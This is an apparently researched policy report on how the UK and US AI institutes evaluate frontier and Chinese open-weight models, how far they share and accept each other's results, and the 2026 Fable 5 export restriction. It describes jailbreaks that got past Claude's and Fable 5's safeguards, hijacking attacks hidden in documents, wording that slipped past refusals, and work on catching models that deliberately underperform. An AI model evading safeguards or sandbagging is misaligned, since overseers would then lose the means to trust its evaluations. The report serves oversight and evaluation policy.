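The institutes agree quite well on GLM-5.2's hacking ability. They used different tasks, and both found the model about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Their agreement is better evidence than two runs of one test would be, because a peculiarity of either task set is less likely to have produced the result.

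The top of AISI's range comes from its longer tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which dates from November 2025. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan. AISI also treated this result as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it had fewer networks to test on.

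The estimates are also less precise than they look. To turn a score into a lag, AISI finds a closed model with a similar score and counts the months between the two releases. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about three months apart, so matching a model to one instead of the other accounts for the whole difference between a lag of four months and one of seven.

CAISI's method is more elaborate. It uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing, to combine many benchmarks into one score. Each model *i* gets an ability, θ*ᵢ*, and each task *j* a difficulty, δ*ⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is

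*pᵢⱼ* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves that task half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where each 400-point gain multiplies the odds of success by ten.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, CAISI gave the model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

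The formula gives each model a single ability score, so the result depends on which subjects are included. For DeepSeek, CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, only one of which was cyber. This probably explains much of the difference between its estimate of eight months and AISI's estimate of five, which was based on short hacking tasks. For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted a separate cyber score, and its estimate moved close to AISI's.

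The choice of benchmarks matters even within a subject. In DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI's evaluation included tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. On one of them, a private set of programming tasks called PortBench, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The two models were within about three points of each other on the public mathematics tests, which had become too easy to separate them.

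Estimates of how far behind DeepSeek was ranged from two to five to eight months in the same spring and summer, and all three could be correct. A minister should use the cyber figure to judge how long hospitals have to prepare for cheap hacking tools, and the broader figure to judge how the Chinese industry is doing.

Although the institutes agree on GLM-5.2, both may have made the same error, because they compared models at similar token limits instead of similar costs. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could make one attempt with Opus 4.6, nearly two with GLM-5.2 or 71 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also said that it had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and had probably underestimated them slightly.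 For an attacker with a fixed budget, the real lag may be shorter than either institute found.

Both estimates also went out of date quickly. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese open models were getting closer to the leading American models. The agreement between the two July reports on GLM-5.2 was therefore very little evidence about its successor.

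### Can a government fairly test its rival's models?

CAISI tests Chinese models partly because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study Chinese frontier models and publish the results. According to NIST, CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek was a response to that plan. CAISI also has a duty to promote American technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who was reportedly helping to manage CAISI, has publicly accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of training that model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5. An official who has accused a company may not want its model to do well in testing.

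It is harder to say which capability result the US government would prefer. If Chinese models are far behind, American industry looks strong and export controls seem to be working. If they are close behind, the case for tighter controls and a bigger CAISI budget is stronger. Evidence of weak safeguards would suit either argument, so that part of CAISI's reports deserves the most scrutiny.

In its safeguard comparison, CAISI tested the American models with the protective classifiers that ordinary users face, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding any. This setup fairly represents what happens when someone downloads the model, and CAISI disclosed the test conditions. However, the results don't show how GLM-5.2 behaves on Z.ai's own service, which may have extra protections.

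There is little sign of bias against GLM-5.2 in the published numbers, however. On hacking, CAISI's estimate was at the generous end of AISI's range. CAISI also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried had worked on the model. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will obey them. In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones where the Chinese model did badly. It could still have chosen a set that favoured American models.

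A government can also influence the record by deciding when to publish. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that the American institute tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of the model's release in 2025. The Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The delay looks more like indecision than bias. But if a department releases results only when they are convenient, foreign readers see only a selection, and the published reports may agree more than the full set would.

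The best reply to the charge of bias is that other people can test an open-weight model for themselves. Several did so with GLM-5.2:

- Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes the private evaluator's tests of a copy running on its own machines. They ranged from short technical tasks to open-ended research on real targets. The model did best on the short tasks, solving three that required several steps.
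- SaferAI, a non-profit, put the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.
- The companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported.

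None of these testers found GLM-5.2 much weaker than CAISI did, and two companies rated it higher. If CAISI's result were slanted to make China look backward, we would expect outsiders to disagree with it more strongly. The higher ratings may come from testing different skills, since finding a flaw is often easier than building a working attack from it.

The outside tests also resolve an apparent contradiction about safeguards. SaferAI said GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, whereas CAISI found that the model refused most hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose. But CAISI also gave the model ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal aim, and the model refused none of them. Its refusals evidently depended more on how a request was worded than on what the request was for.

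Outsiders can't repeat the whole comparison, though. A university can download GLM-5.2 and test it, if it can afford the computers to run a 750-billion-parameter model. But CAISI measured the American models' abilities with their classifiers switched off, which it could do only with the developers' help. An outsider testing the ordinary versions would have some tasks refused and might underestimate the American lead. Outsiders also can't use PortBench, which is private. So only testers whom the American companies trust can check how far ahead the American models are.

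AISI is one of those testers, and it isn't under the US commerce secretary, so its agreement with CAISI partly answers the charge of bias. But AISI isn't neutral, because Britain is an American ally and AISI relies on American companies for early access to their models. According to Just Security, AISI's published assessments covered only American systems until 2026, so it also has a short public record on Chinese ones. Testers at an institute in a country without a frontier developer, or Chinese academics, would share fewer interests with CAISI.

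### The joint tests of 2024

In 2024, AISI and US AISI jointly tested two models before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, launched in October, and OpenAI's o1, launched in December. They gave each developer their findings before launch and published them within a month afterward.

Before that, the two governments had shared a single test. In June 2024 AISI examined the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its results to the American institute. A forum post from the time, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that AISI had probably received only shallow access. If so, the results the American institute received had the same weakness.

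The autumn tests were more ambitious. Each institute ran its own tests, which US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* called "separate but complementary". To test hacking ability, US AISI used 40 public challenges and UK AISI used 47, of which 32 were private. But the institutes tested the same model in the same limited period, used the same basic agent design, and helped each other interpret the findings.

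Together, the American and British institutes' results support only the conclusion that the new Claude model was about as good at hacking as earlier models. It solved 32.5% of the American institute's challenges, slightly below the best earlier model's 35%. In the British institute's tests it was slightly ahead, solving 36% of tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice against 29%. The results point in opposite directions, but each difference was a single task, 13 against 14 in the American tests and five against four in the British ones.

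The tests of o1 show more clearly what a second set of tasks can add. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that o1 solved 45% of the American challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model had solved, while the best earlier model solved 35%. The British tasks showed no such advance, so an official who saw only UK AISI's results would have missed it.

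The British results added information about software engineering. US AISI found o1 about level with the best earlier model at improving machine-learning programs, scoring 48% against 49%. On UK AISI's software tasks, o1 succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 67% for the best earlier model. The faulty tool use may have hurt o1 more on the British tasks, but the American test alone would not have revealed a problem.

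Joint publication didn't catch every mistake. In their joint summary of the o1 tests, the two institutes gave AISI's figure for o1 on apprentice-level hacking tasks as 36%, ten points below the best earlier model's. In the technical report, they gave it as 46%, equal to that model's. A reader of the summary would think that o1 had done worse than the earlier model.

The public got only one institute's biology results for each model, because AISI chose not to publish its own. Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards, the American one with public jailbreaks and the British one with a mix of public and private jailbreaks. The American tests were enough to establish that the safeguards were weak, but the British tests also showed that private jailbreaks worked.

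### One input or two?

A developer can easily make a joint test sound like a single check. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the 2024 exercise in one sentence, as "joint pre-deployment testing" by the two institutes. For hacking and software, that description understated the evidence, because the institutes used different tasks and their joint reports gave each institute's results separately. An official could reasonably count those parts as more than one input, but should count them as fewer than two, since any fault in the model version or the shared agent design would have affected both. For biology, the public record contains one input per model.

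The institutes combined their work more closely when they tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. The assessment used both ExploitBench, which CAISI had used on GLM-5.2, and AISI's The Last Ones. The institutes attributed every result to both of them and didn't say which of them had run each test, or whether either had repeated the other's work.

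On both tests, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but worse than the best American models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best American models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The tests provide two kinds of evidence, but apparently only one measurement of each, so the assessment is closer to one good input than to two institutes confirming each other's results.

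CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark in its own assessment that month. The difference between the two scores shows how much a single measurement can vary. It is small compared with the American lead, but we know about it only because somebody measured the model twice.

A joint test may still be stronger evidence than two separate ones. Staff who check each other's work should catch some faults that either institute would have missed alone, and in 2026 they could combine AISI's simulated networks with CAISI's exploit tests in about a week. In the example of the 1,000 models, two institutes whose errors partly overlapped both passed 36 of the 200 flawed models, or 18%. A joint test that passed fewer than 18% of the flawed models would therefore be more reassuring than two separate clean reports, even though it counted as one input.

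Joint authorship makes doubts harder to see. If one institute thought a model more dangerous than the other did, a single agreed text might leave that out, and a third government would never learn of it. The 2024 joint report avoids much of this problem by giving each institute's results under its own name. Adding a short statement from each institute about anything it disputed would take little work.

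The institutes could also measure how often they miss the same weaknesses. Someone could plant known weaknesses in several models and give both institutes the same amount of time to find them. AISI did something similar in 2025 when it tested ways to catch models that deliberately do badly. If the institutes missed different weaknesses, officials could trust the result much more the next time both reported finding none. If they missed the same ones, a government that can afford a second opinion should get it from a tester that works differently.

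## What do allied institutes share, and do they accept each other's results?

Most governments lack the resources to evaluate every new model themselves, so they depend on what better-equipped institutes tell them. The institutes share a good deal about testing methods, but they share results only when they choose to, and no published agreement requires one government to accept another's findings.

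### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the main forum for this cooperation, opened in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Germany and Italy were also potential members because they had signed the founding statement in Seoul that May. In September the US government confirmed that Kenya would take the last place instead. China, which produces the best open-weight models, is not a member.

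In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes had already done. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The coordinator helps shape the network's work, but there is no sign that it can direct other members.

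According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the network started with a joint statement on risk assessment and more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. It then published three joint testing exercises. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, getting the best performance out of a model, keeping logs and making results comparable. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published since the one in July 2025, so the network's recent output has been advice on testing.

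### What the joint exercises found

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cyber) |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Unnamed, some open-weight and some closed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and a benchmark in 14 languages | 699 prompts covering five kinds of harm, in ten languages | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks, in nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |

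The pilot is the most useful of the three for deciding whether to accept a foreign result. Three institutes gave one public model the same school mathematics problems. Singapore's institute scored it at 89.9% and the American one at 96.4%. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the teams shared their code and logs and found that the gap arose because they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and their programs extracted its final answers in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

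The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams instructed Llama differently. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent time refining the instructions, and it scored 82.7 out of 100. The British team gave it only basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. Neither team made a mistake, but a government that saw only the British score would have thought Llama much worse at reading comprehension than a government that saw only the American score.

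In the language exercise, Singapore's institute ran both models in all ten languages, while other members translated the prompts and marked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English and that protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Mandarin, a model sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions.

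The agent exercise tested whether models would refuse to commit fraud, ignore malicious instructions hidden in files, and carry out harmless tasks without leaking private information. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the smaller one in about 23% (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). Two other models marked the results. On average, their verdicts differed from those of human markers in 23% and 28% of cases, usually because the models were too lenient.

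The automatic markers were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An official in Nairobi who accepted a Kiswahili score from abroad would therefore be relying on automatic marking in one of the languages where it works worst. Adan and colleagues point out that the network has no Indian member that could object to the Telugu and Hindi scores.

For the hacking challenges, the British, European and Australian testers changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI warned in its summary of the results, *International joint testing exercise*, that this might not hold for more capable models or other tests. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's performance on AISI's simulated company network was still improving at 100 million tokens. If the members had set a common limit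 based on the earlier finding, they would all have underestimated the newer model.

The summary also swapped the results for two of the models. In the full report, Model E did worse when testers raised the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, and Model F hardly changed. AISI and its American counterpart had made a similar mistake in their summary of the o1 tests, so a government that relies on foreign results should read the full report.

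A regulator could not have used any of these exercises to decide whether to allow a release. The members were studying methods, and they mostly used models that anyone could already download. They also hid which model got which score. Vij and colleagues name both of their models but label the results "Model A" and "Model B", and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs.

The United States has also become less involved. It helped lead the pilot, but the report on the language exercise doesn't list it among the participants, and it took no part in the agent exercise. The testers did use American software for one of the two sets of hacking challenges. Among the members that remained, the leaders of each exercise also ran the models. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented record of running a model in any of the three exercises, and since Canada is rich, lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

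### Agreements between governments

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, explore staff exchanges, and share information about all their activities. They went further within the year by testing two unreleased models together.

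The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 added a clause on the same partnership. By then the American institute had become CAISI, and the language used for the partnership had changed. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* describes the institutes' shared mission as "to promote secure AI innovation". The deal left existing agreements untouched, so it supplemented the 2024 memorandum.

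Britain's partnership with Canada dates from May 2024. The two countries renewed it in October 2026, with more emphasis on sharing information about the risks of frontier models, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

| Arrangement | Methods and tools | Staff | Results | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum, 2024 | Shared methods, infrastructure and processes | Exchanges to be explored | Information sharing, subject to laws and contracts | Not mentioned |
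| UK–US technology deal, 2025 | Best practice in measurement and standards | Exchange of talent | No specific commitment | Not mentioned |
| UK–Canada partnership, 2026 | Regular exchanges on methods; compatible standards | Exchanges to be explored | Sensitive reports through intelligence allies' channels | Not mentioned; coordinated evaluations to be explored |
| International Network | Joint exercises and guidance | No exchange scheme announced | Published, largely without model names | Not mentioned |

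None of these arrangements requires a government to accept another's finding, wait for it before allowing a release, or respond to it. If AISI told the American centre that it had broken a model's safeguards, the centre would be free to do nothing. The 2025 deal states that it creates no legally binding obligations.

The British and Canadian governments have come closest to mutual recognition. They plan to work on compatible standards that would "enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices. That might one day help a company that protects its models to a Canadian standard satisfy a British customer. But the plan covers companies' practices, and neither government has promised to adopt the other institute's assessment of a model.

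The 2025 deal also made cooperation on AI conditional on the two countries making progress on trade. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025 after pressing for concessions in other areas of trade, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). TRT World reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the deal could resume.

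The institutes seem to have kept working together despite the suspension, since they published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven months later. Their staff had cooperated before the deal existed and evidently didn't need it. However, goodwill between testers offers little protection when a government objects. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the developers to hold back new models until American agencies had reviewed them. Britain had no agreement under which it could insist on access.

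### What stops institutes from sharing

The 2024 memorandum allows the institutes to share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". It therefore doesn't override any agreement with a developer that forbids AISI to pass on results. This lets a developer influence which governments hear about a weakness before launch. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as a safeguard they haven't repaired yet, but those reasons apply less strongly to an allied institute than to the public.

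Secrecy rules are another obstacle. When testers check a model's answers against classified information about weapons, the result may be classified too. Britain and Canada plan to use the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Six of the network's ten members are outside that alliance. These members, such as France, Japan and Kenya, might learn only that a model had caused concern, without the evidence to judge how serious it was.

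According to UK AISI's summary, Canada's institute has proposed that evaluators state their aims and methods clearly and withhold only sensitive details, such as working jailbreaks or test questions about weapons. This is sensible, but it would help more with findings about ordinary safeguards than with findings about weapons, where the method itself may be sensitive.

Export rules can also limit what institutes share. American law can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen as an export, even inside the United States. A test score is unlikely to count, but a working exploit that a model produced during the test might, and so might access to the model. Because the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, a cautious company lawyer would probably want permission before sharing such an exploit or model access abroad.

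Even without these legal obstacles, members would have unequal access to unreleased models, because joining the network doesn't entitle an institute to see them. AISI negotiated its own access with each company, and its staff and budget give it more to offer in return than most institutes have. Adan and colleagues found that Kenya's access to models in the joint exercises came through the organisers, with no documented right to renew it. An institute in that position can't check a foreign institute's report before the model is launched.

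The institutes share software much more freely than results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's testing framework. Sharing software avoids the difficulties of sharing results because software contains no information about any particular model.

### How recognition works for software and aircraft

Computer security has had a working system of mutual recognition since the late 1990s. The Common Criteria are a shared standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A licensed laboratory tests the product, a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, and more than 30 countries accept that certificate without repeating the tests. The members also inspect each other's certifying bodies. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those of other members.

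Governments have limited this trust. In 2014, after more than a decade of experience, the members narrowed the range of certificates they recognise automatically. They now do so only at the lower levels of scrutiny or for products tested against common requirements that the members wrote together. Before 2014, recognition extended to somewhat higher levels.

Aviation regulators depend on each other even more. The authority in an aircraft maker's home country approves a new design. Other authorities then validate that approval, usually by examining new or unusual features and areas where their own rules differ. Boeing's home authority is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees. European passengers were therefore relying partly on Boeing's checks of its own aircraft.

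Foreign regulators stopped deferring to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the Boeing 737 MAX after two of the airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. After the second crash, in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft. China grounded it on 11 March, Britain and the European Union did so on 12 March, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

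Foreign regulators then did much of the work they had previously left to the Americans. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself. It also reviewed more of the flight controls than the repair required, and its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. Canada ran its own test flights. Regulators from several countries joined a review of the original approval and found that the FAA hadn't properly understood MCAS, partly because it had received information about the system in fragments.

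The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020. Canada and EASA took about two months longer and added their own conditions, such as a procedure that lets pilots silence a false stall warning. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights until January 2023. Europe still validates American approvals but now examines them more closely.

EASA could quickly stop trusting the FAA because it had kept its own engineers and test pilots and had the legal power to ground the aircraft. Boeing also had a strong reason to cooperate, because it needed European customers. A government that accepted foreign AI evaluations and closed its own testing team would lack that expertise when it needed it. Britain has the expertise but no specific power to restrict a model, and the European Commission, which has that power, is still looking for testers.

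### Where the comparison fails

An aircraft certificate records that a design meets published requirements. Frontier models have no such requirements, and neither AISI nor the American centre declares a model safe. In the pilot exercise, three competent teams tested a public model on school mathematics and got noticeably different scores until they compared their code. Governments can't sensibly promise to accept each other's verdicts on bioweapons until their institutes can reliably reproduce each other's scores on much easier questions. The network's new guidance may help the institutes agree on methods, which they have to do first.

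Models also change after testing. A developer can replace an online model or loosen its safeguards within hours. AISI's first result for Claude Mythos Preview was out of date once Anthropic's partners had received a newer version. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product, and a significant change requires a new evaluation. Recognition of AI evaluations would similarly have to cover a named version with named safeguards, and developers would have to announce every significant change.

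An unchanged model can become more dangerous as attackers find new jailbreaks and build better tools for it, so a safeguard that worked in June may no longer work in August. Common Criteria certificates, which have the same problem, normally expire after five years. A certificate for a frontier model might need to expire after a few months.

Recognition would also be lopsided. In aviation, Europe relies on American approval of Boeing's aircraft and the United States relies on European approval of Airbus's, so each side has a reason to treat the other's work fairly. Most frontier models are American, so Britain or Japan would accept American results much more often than the United States would accept theirs, and would have little leverage if the American centre's standards slipped.

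The American centre also has to promote the industry it tests. The FAA had a similar mandate until 1996, when Congress removed it after critics argued that it conflicted with safety. Removing the mandate didn't prevent the 737 MAX disaster, so an agency without one can still do poor work. But the American centre's duty to promote the industry would be an additional risk for a foreign government that automatically accepted its results.

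### Divide the work or repeat it?

Governments could save money by having each institute test one risk for all of them. AISI might test for cyber-attack risks, the American centre might cover nuclear weapons, and Singapore's institute might test safeguards in different languages. France's institute has advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. If an American result would settle that decision, repeating the test in Britain is probably a waste.

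Whether specialisation catches more flaws than having both institutes test everything depends on how much testers gain from extra time and how much their misses overlap. Suppose two institutes each have four weeks to test a model for two risks. An institute that spends all four weeks on one risk misses 20% of the serious flaws, while one that spends two weeks on each risk misses 30%. If both institutes cover both risks and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 9% of the flaws, which is much better than specialising. If the second institute misses 80% of what the first missed, together they miss 24%, which is slightly worse than specialising.

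When tests are long, one specialist institute can catch more flaws than two institutes that have only two weeks each. If each of the two misses half of the flaws, 25% escape both even if their misses are unrelated, while a specialist misses 20%. This could easily happen with the hardest hacking exercises, which take a model many hours per attempt, and with experiments involving human volunteers, which are useless if testers have to stop halfway.

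These figures hold only if the specialist is available and willing to report. AISI suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months in 2026 after its agents attacked real systems. If the allies had assigned all such testing to AISI, no government institute would have been doing it during those months. By August, the American centre had stopped publishing some of its safety reports. A country that relied on the centre for a particular risk wouldn't have known whether the centre had found no problems or had found some and not published them.

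Repetition also catches ordinary errors. Singapore's institute learned that its mathematics score was more than six points too low only because two other institutes had run the same test. If a single specialist institute had run it, there would have been no other score to compare, and the mistake might have gone into every ally's records. Common software wouldn't have solved this by itself. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* rightly argues that consistent infrastructure makes joint testing more efficient, but it can also produce the same error in every institute's results.

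Some institutes are better suited than others to certain work. Kenyan testers are better placed than British ones to write realistic Kiswahili scams, and only a nuclear power can check a model's answers against its own weapons secrets. Good tests also take a long time to build. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy network, and its allies would gain little by each spending as long on something similar.

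Allied institutes would probably do best to divide up the work of building tests and repeat the most important measurements. For instance, AISI could build the cyber exercises, while another institute reran a few of them on each major model with its own agent and prompts and wrote some private tasks that AISI never saw. If one institute finds a universal jailbreak, a short repeat on the launch version would be enough. A clean result on biological weapons deserves a full second examination, because the first institute's report wouldn't reveal a flaw it had missed, and such a flaw could lead to many deaths.

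A smaller ally could contribute without matching AISI's budget if the larger institutes gave it direct access to the model and let it lead one part of the work, as Adan and colleagues recommend. It would then keep enough skill to notice when a foreign result looked wrong. The larger institutes could also promise to answer its questions within a week, which none of the current agreements requires.

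## What happened when the United States restricted Fable 5 after British and American testing?

Allied governments can lose access to a frontier model even after their own testers have examined it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic switched it off worldwide. British and American government testers had tried to break the model's safeguards before launch, and neither group is publicly known to have recommended withdrawing it. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, made the report that prompted the order.

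### Testing and release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that pass risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on hacking because the classifiers sent such requests to the older model. The risk of releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on whether users could get past the classifiers.

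According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not break down those hours, but ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* reports that more than 1,000 came from a bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws. Accounts of the launch say AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief first round of testing. The system card concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

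UK AISI's partial success is the closest thing to a public warning from either institute, and the public learned of it from the developer. The system card has separate sections on AISI's tests of the model's hacking ability and safeguards, but AISI's own list of posts has nothing about Fable 5 between 8 and 30 June. CAISI doesn't seem to have published an account of its tests either.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model this disruptive. A source close to Anthropic later said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection. But officials may already have been uneasy. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cited a Washington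 Post report that Anthropic had headed for conflict with the government on 2 June, when it added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. If so, the dispute over access to these models began before anyone reported a jailbreak.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and shared a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House then asked the NSA to check Amazon's findings, and that the NSA concluded the safeguards could fail.

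Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without giving details of the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported from a copy seen by Bloomberg. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown.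 Americans could lawfully have kept using Fable 5, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called the restriction the first export control to target specific AI models. Its legal basis is doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries such as Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to all foreign nationals and named no such use.

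It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. The rules on sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States apply only if someone releases it to them, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the model's parameters. The government might reply that a foreign laboratory could collect enough answers to train a copy. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this weak, because under the same rules sharing a finished program doesn't count as releasing its source code, even if someone could laboriously reconstruct the code. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

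### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) quotes Lutnick's letter, in which he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

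The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, citing the BBC, reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. He said in a public post that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government". He did not cite a test result or describe a standard the model had met.

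### How serious was the bypass?

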